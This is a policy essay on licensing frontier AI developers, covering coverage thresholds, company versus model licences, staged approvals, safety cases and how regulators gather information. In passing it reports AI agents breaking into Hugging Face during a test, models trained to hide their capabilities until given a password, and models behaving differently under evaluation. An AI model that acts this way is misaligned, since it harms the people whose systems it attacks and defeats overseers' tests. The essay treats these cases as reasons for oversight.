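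A developer's revenue is easier to measure. The heavier duties in the state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Obernolte-Trahan draft used the same figure, which would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). But a start-up with no sales could raise $5 billion and train a very dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

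Research spending is closer to the law's concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The part about plans is essential for licensing, because without it the law might not reach a new developer until its model already existed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its thresholds by compute, revenue and spending. It covers any developer that has started training a model above 10^26 operations. The developer becomes "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It becomes "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below, according to the *Section-by-Section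 Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. These figures may change. Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported.

Because of its 36-month window, the bill would be slow to move a new competitor into a higher tier. A company that started from nothing and spent $4 billion a year would take two and a half years to reach the top tier, and the start-up with no sales would never leave the bottom one.

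Testing a model's capabilities is the most direct way to measure the danger. Officials might check whether the model can help an amateur make a pathogen, or break into a network without human help. But they can't test a model before it exists, so the result comes too late to decide who needs a licence to train one. The result also depends on how long the model has to work on each problem, because many models do better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under regulation.

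With case-by-case designation, an official names a company or model that the law will cover. The European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute line. President Trump's executive order on a voluntary framework left the choice of covered models to the director of the National Security Agency, Mondaq reports. Thomas would use designation against new companies that have clearly organised themselves to avoid the rules. Designation is the most flexible test and the easiest to abuse, since a minister could designate a company for political reasons. A statute should therefore list the grounds for designation, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal.

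| Test | Threshold now | Status | Can a company apply it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in three US states; 10^25 in the EU | Law | Yes, approximately |
| Revenue | $500 million a year in three US states | Law | Yes, but it says little about the model |
| AI spending | $1 billion or $10 billion over 36 months, with revenue tests | Bill | Yes, if the law counts planned spending |
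| Tested capability | No agreed number | Mostly developers' own policies | No |
| Designation | Set by officials | Law in the EU | Only if officials act early |

### Companies or models

A licensing law can cover whole companies or individual models. Medicines regulators approve individual drugs, while bank supervisors oversee whole banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. What a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous, but a bank can quickly make a safe product risky by managing its money badly. An AI developer can likewise make a safe model risky by changing its safeguards or letting someone steal it.

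SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Much of the improvement came from computing that the models used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

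Regulating the company has the clearest advantage when the danger comes from how models are used together. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that contains a lot of it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the agent could get the information from the weaker model. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each well below the compute threshold. A regulator that oversees the company can ask how it combines its models.

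It can also ask about dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging the security systems or a foreign government trying to steal a powerful training method.

Fine-tuning also makes model-by-model regulation difficult, because someone has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers adjust their models constantly, so requiring a new licence for every adjustment would be impractical. But a series of small changes could add up to a dangerous model that nobody had approved. If the regulator licenses the company instead, it can require regular reports on capabilities and an extra report before any major change, whether or not the developer calls the result a new model.

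This approach covers only the biggest spenders, so it would miss a small company whose model was well behind the frontier but could still help someone build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. They expect that a world with such models would need heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and perhaps strict limits on who may possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty.

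The argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out using training compute as the trigger. Some of its supporters accept that a law could cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate everything that company does. This would suit a licensing law well, because a planned training run is a definite event that a company can report in advance. A trigger based on AI research spending would be harder to apply, since an accountant might take months to decide which of Google's costs count.

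### How a compute threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 10^26 operations to train a model that has some dangerous skill. If that number falls by a factor of three each year, it will be about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will be about 2.8 × 10^24.

In 2026 the training run would use ten thousand chips for just under four months. The last column shows how many of the same chips a run of the same length would need two years later.

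| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | About 3,100 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 280 |

In every row, a developer could build the dangerous model after a year without crossing the American threshold. In the sixfold case, the developer could also stay below the EU's threshold after two years.

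Nobody knows how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The paper's data ended in 2023, before reasoning models such as o1. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

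Progress may also come in jumps. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a claim by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that letting a model reason before answering is like making it 100,000 times more efficient. Even if he overstated the gain a thousandfold, the remaining hundredfold gain would equal more than four years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

A fixed threshold covers more and more models because companies keep buying more computing power. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq. The regulator would then be licensing many companies far behind the frontier, and would still miss those that had found a way to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

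Whether officials should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. They would have to lower it every year to keep covering models with a particular dangerous skill, but raise it to keep covering only the few leading companies.

### Who should change the number

The FRONTIER Act would give this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but never lower them. This restriction doesn't fit well with the bill's own criteria, which require the Under Secretary to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency. Such gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

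Changing the thresholds would also be slow. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and changes would take effect at least 180 days after publication. If officials worked only as fast as the bill requires, about two and a half years could pass between changes. In that time, the compute needed for a given skill would fall about 16-fold at the threefold annual rate and about 88-fold at the sixfold rate.

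California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature, with advice from the California Department of Technology. The factors listed in the Act include whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will cover it, and how simple the test is to apply. Both are sensible aims for a licensing law too, but its definitions should be able to change without a legislative vote.

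Thomas would let the government supervisor set the threshold, with technical advice from the industry body, because established developers would gain from setting it to suit themselves. A dedicated licensing regulator should have the same power and be able to raise or lower the threshold. A review every six months would limit the drift to about 1.7-fold at the threefold rate and 2.4-fold at the sixfold rate. A higher threshold could take effect immediately, since it only removes duties, while a lower one would need a few months' notice. If a model turned out to be dangerous in the meantime, the regulator could designate its developer.

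A lower threshold would cover many harmless models as well as the dangerous ones, so the regulator shouldn't require a licence from every developer above it. These developers could register and describe their plans, and the regulator could then designate the few that need a licence.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some laws apply only once a developer offers a model to the public, so they do not cover models that a company keeps for its own work, such as writing software, trading shares or training the next model.

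The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, shows how much the choice of which systems to cover can matter. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill would probably not have applied to the event that prompted it.

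California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For licensing, the simplest solution is to require the licence before training begins. California's definition of a developer is a starting point. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it covers anyone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough computing to cross the threshold. A licensing law would only have to apply before training starts instead of once it has begun.

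### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose numerical settings, or weights, the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The regulator can suspend the developer's licence, but this won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

It is also hard to say who counts as the developer of a modified copy. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes it, and a student then fine-tunes it on a rented chip. The Illinois law adds the operations used in fine-tuning to the original total, so the student's version is over the threshold. One reading of the law would make the student a frontier developer. An amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly had wording on people who produce a modified version, but the final definition of a frontier developer omits it.

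The European Commission's guidance of July 2025 treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the result if the modification used more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold would exempt a student who makes small changes to a model, but also a criminal who removes its safeguards, since that usually takes very little computing.

Thomas would regulate the American businesses that offer such models. They could deploy only versions listed on a public register of tested models, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. This should work reasonably well for companies with a reputation to lose, but not for someone running a model on a private computer.

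The best chance to prevent harm comes before the original developer publishes the model's weights. A licensing law should therefore require separate permission to publish them, even if the developer already sells access to the model. The FRONTIER Act moves slightly in this direction by counting the release of weights as a substantial change to a model. A foreign developer outside the regulator's reach could still publish its own weights, which no national licence can fully prevent.

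### Foreign developers

The state laws reach any developer whose models are available to people in the state, wherever it is based. They are harder to apply to a company with no staff or property there, so a licensing law must also put duties on local intermediaries. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from providing a foreign model unless the version they offered in the US met the American rules. He expects this to cover business use much better than individual use, and says businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

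Inspecting foreign developers is harder because some tests for cyber and biological dangers involve secret information, and foreign nationals can't get the necessary American security clearances. Thomas favours an eventual agreement under which each country tests its own developers and the others recognise its approvals. This could work between allies with similar standards, but is much less likely to work between the United States and China.

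### Companies that split themselves up

A developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Most of the laws and bills therefore combine the figures of affiliates, which are companies under the same control. The Illinois General Assembly counts both direct and indirect control, and its definition of a "person" includes a group of people acting in concert.

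The FRONTIER Act's looser definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it might exclude a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but a company with $10 billion at stake could afford to argue for the literal reading in court.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already look through artificial structures in banking, bankruptcy and employment law. They also expect evasion to be obvious in such a small industry. Evasion through shell companies probably would be, but a genuine partnership would be harder to recognise as evasion. If one independent company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sold it to another, which trained it with 4 × 10^25 more, neither would have used 10^26 on its own. Counting all the operations used to train the model, whoever did the training, closes this gap. The law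 could then exempt anyone whose own contribution was small, so that ordinary users of open-weight models wouldn't need a licence.

### What Britain could ask for

A country with few developers of its own has to decide whether to require licences based on where companies train their models or where they sell them. If Britain required a licence only for training done in Britain, the rule would cover Google DeepMind's work there and little other frontier development. DeepMind could also avoid the licence by training its models abroad, and Britain would lose investment without making anyone safer.

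Basing the licence requirement on sales would cover the American companies, but they could respond by withholding their products. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain's international leverage as limited because Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Developers may comply, as OpenAI did when it brought ChatGPT back to Italy, or withhold products, as Meta did with models in the EU.

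A developer will presumably compare its British profits with the extra cost of complying there. That cost is small if Britain requires documents and tests the company must already produce elsewhere. According to Mondaq, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and released a governance framework designed to match the rules of all three states. This is encouraging, though those laws mostly require disclosure. A company would have much more reason to delay its British launch if Britain alone could hold up a release for six months.

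Delaying a new model's release in Britain alone would carry a security risk, because foreign attackers might have the model while British hospitals did not. The regulator should therefore refuse a licence only when keeping the model out of Britain would itself prevent serious harm.

Britain's best option is probably to license companies that train frontier models in the country or sell them there on a large scale, but to accept an equivalent approval from a trusted foreign regulator. No foreign regulator yet grants such approvals. Until one does, Britain could accept test results and safety documents instead, and ask only for anything missing.

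### Would a licence protect the leading companies?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that licensing would concentrate the market is serious. An established developer can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over billions of dollars in sales, while a new competitor has to pay before it has any customers. Established developers could also lobby for rules that suit their own methods. Licensed companies might even win customers who came to regard unlicensed ones as unsafe.

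If the threshold is set high, a start-up that builds a medical app on somebody else's model would not need a licence, and neither would a university laboratory with a few hundred chips. Thomas argues that compliance costs are small compared with the cost of frontier computing. For example, if compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget. It would take 40% of a $50 million budget, so the licence requirement shouldn't apply to companies of that size.

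Licensing can burden developers with delay as well as expense. A new developer that has hired researchers and rented chips could lose its investors while it waits for permission, whereas an established one can keep selling its existing models. Licensing is therefore likely to favour established companies most when the regulator is slow.

Tiered requirements can make compliance costs rise more gradually as a company grows. A developer might register at the first threshold, undergo audits at the second and need a full licence only at the third, so that it has already done much of the work by the time it applies. Costs will still jump somewhat at each threshold, and some companies will stay just below one to avoid the increase. Tiers also can't make frontier AI a competitive industry, because the cost of chips and researchers would keep most companies out even without a regulator.

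Protecting small competitors also conflicts with covering every dangerous model. As training gets cheaper, more small companies will be able to build models that only the leading developers can afford today. Exempting these companies because they are small would leave their dangerous models uncovered, but including them all would put the heaviest burden on the companies least able to bear it. The regulator could reduce the conflict by testing small companies' models at public expense and designating only those that prove dangerous. It would then need enough testers to examine far more than five companies' models.

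## Writing the licence: application, conditions and approval points

A company inside the perimeter needs a licence, and the law has to define what that licence covers. The regulator could license the company, each large training run or each release of a model. The choice determines how early officials can refuse permission and how much they know about the model when they do.

### Company, training run or release

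Under American law, a drug company can't market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* attributes much of the agency's power to its control of that step. An FDA review team has six to ten months to decide, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving frontier models. Google's proposal for an industry body, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, allows only "up to thirty days" before release. Read literally, that sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could hand over its model two days before launch.

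A big advantage of a release licence is that officials can test the finished model. But an AI developer can use a model without selling it, whereas a drug company earns nothing from a drug it never sells. AI Now also found that the existing requirements for entering the AI market are haphazard. For example, cloud services need a security certification before they can hold US federal data, but this requirement doesn't apply to the rest of the industry.

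*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to start licensing before a model's release. Somebody could steal or leak the model before then. Developers also let staff and paid testers use models before the public can, and some may never release a model, selling only what it helps them invent. A licence required only for release would leave all of this unregulated, including tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

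Governments already regulate some dangerous things before anyone sells them. The United States requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft. It also requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens to register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. A frontier model is more like a pathogen than a drug in this respect, because the danger begins when somebody possesses it.

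| What the regulator licenses | What officials can examine | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its security, staff, finances and record | A new model far more dangerous than its earlier ones |
| The training run | A plan and a forecast | Abilities that nobody predicted, and later changes |
| The release | The finished model | Theft, leaks and internal use before release |

These gaps are a good reason to license the company and add staged approvals like those used in the North Sea. The company would need approval before each large training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it.

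### Approval at every stage

*Certified Safe* describes how staged approval might work. Its imaginary regulator, the Federal AI Administration, borrows most of its methods from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft.

A developer planning a training run above 10^26 operations would apply for authorisation to train. It would describe the model and its data, give a timetable, forecast the model's abilities, and explain its safety measures and the security of its data centres.

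The forecasts are the most original part of the scheme. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can test each one. They would have to predict the model's test scores at several checkpoints, with a range for each. Officials might pause the training if the predictions were too low, and the developer would have to pay for unnecessary safeguards if they were too high. Officials could also stop a run that was going much better than expected, for example if the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through. But by the scheme's own account, its forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly, which are the ones a regulator would most like to know about.

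During training, the developer and the regulator would agree what the finished model must achieve and how to test it. Aviation requirements of this kind are very specific. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at 400 feet after take-off. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. After training, the developer would run the agreed tests, and officials with full access to the model would repeat a sample of them. The approval would list the permitted uses, and every other use would be illegal.

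*Certified Safe* describes secret training as a fairly minor problem, because large training runs are hard to hide. But it describes secret internal use as a serious one, because a developer could copy a model as soon as training ended and give the copy to its engineers.

Officials might also test the wrong model, or the right one might behave differently during tests than in use. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have similarly trained AI models to act less capable than they are until somebody enters a password.

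*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes much broader licensing, with three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and they would have to verify their customers' identities. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable. The American edition would also require these companies to declare their intended purposes and sectors.

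Licensing data centres would give the regulator a way to stop an unlicensed training run. But ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 operations a second equals only about a hundred chips running at 10^15 each, which would take more than three years to reach its own training threshold. President Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold for computing clusters a thousand times higher. ControlAI's figure would bring in many university laboratories. The application licence would add thousands of ordinary businesses, and even with automatic approvals, someone would have to check that applicants had described their products honestly. A regulator built for five developers should raise the compute threshold sharply and leave most applications to sector regulators.

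### Standing conditions in nuclear licences

British nuclear law already combines a licence for the company with later approval points. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a site licence to build or run a reactor, and it can't transfer the licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, and breaking one is a criminal offence.

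Most of the conditions require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for something, such as training staff or modifying equipment, and let the company work out the details. ONR can then ask to approve the arrangements. Once approved, they are binding, and the company can't change them without ONR's agreement.

Other conditions let ONR divide construction or modification into stages and forbid the company to start the next stage without ONR's consent. The company building Hinkley Point C received its site licence in 2012, but it still needed consent to lay the concrete base of the first reactor building, and ONR gave that consent in 2018. Much of the time in between went on financing and preparing the project. ONR can also require its consent before a reactor restarts after planned maintenance.

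A frontier AI licence could follow the same pattern. These conditions are illustrative:

- The licensee shall protect its models from theft according to a security plan that the Authority has approved.
- The licensee shall obtain the Authority's consent before it starts a covered training run, uses the resulting model internally or releases it.
- The licensee shall keep a safety case for every covered model and correct it when new evidence contradicts it.
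- The licensee shall be able to shut down every copy of a model that it runs, and shall test this ability twice a year.
- The licensee shall assess the effect on safety before it cuts or reorganises the teams that test and secure its models.
- The licensee shall obtain the Authority's consent before control of the company changes.

The condition on cutting teams comes from nuclear licensing, where operators must keep enough competent staff and control any changes to their organisation. Otherwise, an AI developer could halve its safety team without breaking any rule. The condition on changes of control would close the gap that ministers found in North Sea licensing.

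Nuclear licensing is a better model for the form of an AI licence than for its pace. A reactor works in much the same way for decades, while a developer may change a model every few weeks. An AI licence therefore has to specify the few changes that need consent.

### The safety case

At each approval point, officials would base their decisions mainly on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the reforms that followed the Piper Alpha disaster. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI developers might have to submit one before deploying a new frontier system.

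A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that somebody can check. Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model won't give amateurs significant help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer might argue that the model can't produce the necessary information. The evidence could be a trial in which amateurs who plan laboratory work with the model do no better than those who plan it without.

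If the model does have the knowledge, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards stop people from extracting that knowledge. The developer could show that experts had spent weeks trying to defeat the safeguards and failed. But a thief who stole the model could remove the safeguards, so this argument also depends on the model being secure against theft. Writing the argument out lets officials see that a weakness in the company's computer security would undermine its claim about pathogens.

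A safety case depends as much on the setting in which the model will be used as on the model itself. A case for letting 200 employees use a model on isolated computers wouldn't justify releasing it to the public. Before training there is no model to test, so the first safety case has to cover the training itself, including who can access the model and what would make the developer stop.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it already knows what it wants to conclude. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger of fire. A licence should therefore require the developer to appoint a separate team to look for flaws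 in its safety case, and to send that team's findings to the regulator unedited.

ControlAI wants a strict rule that nobody should develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case for its dangerous capabilities. (In the American edition, a stray "cannot" reverses the meaning.) The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on developers and deployers, but its effect depends on how officials interpret "robust". If they took it to mean near-certainty, they could approve almost nothing.

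### Broad principles or detailed rules

A licence condition can set a principle, such as "frontier systems should be safe and secure", or a rule, such as a requirement to run a particular test in a particular way. Schuett and colleagues explain that rules are easier to follow and enforce but go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes, while principles adapt better to new technology but leave companies less sure what they have to do.

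They recommend starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges. The level of detail should vary by subject. They think a regulator can already specify what developers must report about their models, but should set an objective for preventing misuse, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaking, because the best techniques keep changing.

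The paper states that its advice assumes that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, that developers' interests differ from the public's, and that large companies can cope with legal uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, more detailed rules might be better, according to the paper. It also states that the conflict of interest supports either principles or detailed rules, since a company might exploit a vague principle or find a way around a precise rule.

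The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is often true of the technical work, because a good engineer can find a flaw in an argument that she could not have written herself. But a company may appeal a refusal, and the regulator can defend its decision in court much more easily if the company skipped a test required by a specific condition than if the regulator was simply not convinced.

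The legal risk is greatest in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. AI Now recommends that Congress expressly give any new agency the power to interpret ambiguities in its statute. A licensing law should also state that the regulator can set conditions and approval points, so that developers can't challenge the whole system as beyond the regulator's powers.

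ONR's approach would avoid much of this argument. The licence would require adequate arrangements for testing a model's ability to attack computer networks, and each developer would propose its own method. Once the regulator had approved the method, the developer would have to follow it. This is manageable for five firms but would be impractical for thousands. One developer might get an easier licence because the officials handling its application were more lenient. If the regulator published the approved methods, leaving out any details that would help an attacker, rivals and researchers could object to lenient ones.

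### One developer's route through the system

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, wants to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. This would occupy 40,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, for just under three months. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Stage | Main evidence | Deadline | If officials have not decided by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company licence | Security plan, finances, responsible executives and safety record | 90 days | Larkfield cannot train covered models |
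| Training run | Training plan, forecasts of the model's abilities and reasons to stop | 30 days | Training cannot start |
| Internal use | Test results, limits on what the model can reach and plans to monitor it | 14 days | The model stays in its test environment |
| Release | Full safety case, outside test results and a plan for withdrawing the model | 30 days after the last evidence arrives | Internal use continues, but Larkfield cannot release the model |
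| Major update | Comparison with the approved version and a repeated sample of tests | 14 days | The approved version stays in service |

Larkfield applies for a company licence before it rents the chips. Inspectors find that several contractors could copy its models without anyone noticing. The regulator grants the licence but forbids any covered training until Larkfield fixes the problem.

**The training run.** Larkfield forecasts that, halfway through training, its model will solve between 40% and 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 65%, so Larkfield has to revise its forecast. Officials ask whether they would have approved the run if they had seen the new forecast at the start. They decide they would have, but only with stronger security, so they pause the training until Larkfield has installed it.

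Larkfield's engineers want to use the model internally as soon as training ends. Officials let 200 employees use it to write software on isolated computers, but do not let the model change its own monitoring software. Approval for internal use is the easiest to evade, so the deadline for a decision is short to reduce the temptation.

**Release.** Officials have been testing checkpoints for months by this point, and Larkfield has sent them its results as they became available, so 30 days is reasonable for the remaining work. The main problem with a review that only starts 30 days before release is that this is far too little time for officials who have never seen the model. Officials repeat some of Larkfield's tests without telling the company which ones, and find that one safeguard fails. They allow Larkfield to release the model to a small group of vetted businesses while it repairs the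 safeguard.

Three months later, Larkfield wants to let the model work alone for several days and control other companies' software. This is a major update, so it needs the regulator's approval. Under Larkfield's licence, an update is major if it takes the model's abilities outside the approved range, gives the model a new kind of access, weakens a safeguard or publishes the model's weights. Larkfield only has to notify the regulator of other updates. Officials can reclassify an update, because Larkfield will be tempted to call every one minor. Larkfield can release urgent security fixes immediately, because waiting for approval would leave users exposed, but it must report them the same day.

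Larkfield cannot gain approval by default when officials miss a deadline, though American drug companies once could. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day period. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the first deadline pass. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold.

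### How often the regulator would be wrong

If five developers each applied four times a year, for a training run, internal use, a release and a major update, the regulator would review 20 applications. We assume that one of the 20 is unacceptable, and that the review catches 80% of unacceptable applications and wrongly holds up 10% of acceptable ones. These figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured how accurate such a review would be.

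The regulator would approve 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 bad models a year, or one every five years on average. It would also delay 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 good ones a year. The chance that it approves at least one bad model over five years is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

| Assumptions | Bad models approved per year | Good models delayed per year | Chance of a bad approval in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.2 | 1.9 | 67% |
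| The review catches only 50% of bad applications | 0.5 | 1.9 | 97% |
| Two applications a year are unacceptable | 0.4 | 1.8 | 89% |
| A stricter review catches 95% but wrongly holds 30% | 0.05 | 5.7 | 23% |
| A second, independent review can also hold a model | 0.04 | 3.6 | 18% |

Even a fairly good review would probably approve a dangerous model within five years. Under the starting assumptions, the regulator would hold 2.7 models a year, of which only 0.8 would be unacceptable. Developers could truthfully complain that about 70% of holds were mistakes, which would make the review look worse than it was, because it would still stop most of the dangerous models.

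The second review seems to offer the best protection, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first review's. Two teams using the same tests would miss many of the same dangers. Mistakes may also repeat from year to year, because if the tests can't detect a certain kind of danger, officials might approve every model that has it. In the extreme case where mistakes always repeat, the chance of any bad approval in five years would fall from 67% to 20%, but if one occurred, the regulator would approve five bad models instead of one.

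Supervision after approval can reduce the harm without delaying more good models. If officials caught half of the bad approvals before any damage occurred, the chance of missing at least one in five years would fall from 67% to 41%. Limited releases would help too, because a mistaken hold does much less harm if some customers can use the model during it. Both are reasons to put more effort into the licence's continuing conditions than into making each approval decision perfect.

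### When the tests are not good enough

The most serious objection to approval is the lack of a settled science for testing frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues add that models soon get top marks on the available tests and that results often come without an uncertainty estimate. *Certified Safe* rates two of the central tasks as deep problems: listing everything a safe model must do, and proving that the model does it all. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulating too early could lock in immature methods, and thought licensing would be excessive for the models of the time.

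Officials can assess a company's practices before they are able to certify its models. They can check whether a thief could copy a model, whether outside testers had enough time, whether somebody has the authority to stop a training run and whether the shutdown procedure works. Nguyen and colleagues favour this approach, and would certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on a single day. A developer that fails these checks shouldn't be training a frontier model, however well the model scores.

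Tests are also more useful for refusing permission than for granting it. If a model helps testers break into a secure network, officials know that it has a dangerous ability. If it doesn't, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have hidden what it could do. A regulator can therefore refuse a model based on one test, but it should approve one only with limits that reflect what the tests might have missed. For example, the regulator might restrict a model to isolated systems at first, then relax the limits as evidence accumulates.

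Licensing the process carries its own risk, because a careful company can still build a harmful model. Customers may also assume that "licensed" means "safe" and take fewer precautions. Each approval should therefore come with a public notice listing which claims officials tested themselves and which they accepted on the developer's word.

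## Getting the information the regulator needs

Nearly all the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. The developer's engineers know which safeguards failed, which training runs they abandoned and how they use new models that outsiders don't yet know about. Officials start with a finished product and whatever the company has published.

Developers don't know everything about their own systems either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for misbehaviour and found a break-in that its staff had missed for almost two months. A regulator therefore needs a way to make developers look for problems they haven't noticed, as well as the right to see what they already know.

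### Seven sources of information

| Source | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | Trends in computing use, test results, security and staffing | The company learns what officials look for and prepares for it |
| Demands for documents | The reasons for a decision, and who objected | Officials have to know what to ask for |
| Access to models, including unreleased ones | What a model can do before the public has it | The model may behave differently during a test |
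| Incident reports | What went wrong, and where | A company can't report what it hasn't noticed |
| Whistleblowers | Problems that managers would rather hide | Staff may fear for their jobs |
| Computing providers | How much computing a developer rented | Providers can't easily tell what the chips were doing |
| Inspectors based in the company | Daily practice, and doubts that nobody writes down | Inspectors may come to think like the company |

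A regulator can best obtain documents by requiring companies to supply them routinely. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September, two months after it happened, and sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month. His lawsuit claims that the company answered with public material and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested this claim, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A licensing regulator would be in a stronger position than Bonta because it could require documents before anything went wrong, as the NSTA does, and withhold its next approval until they arrived.

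Evaluators can have more or less access to a model. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without its usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it reasons towards an answer. Testing a model without guardrails shows what a thief could do with it, and the chain of thought may show whether the model detected that it was being tested. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

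Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR designed the assessment to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. This schedule would suit a regulator that licenses companies, though the law should give it a right to this access.

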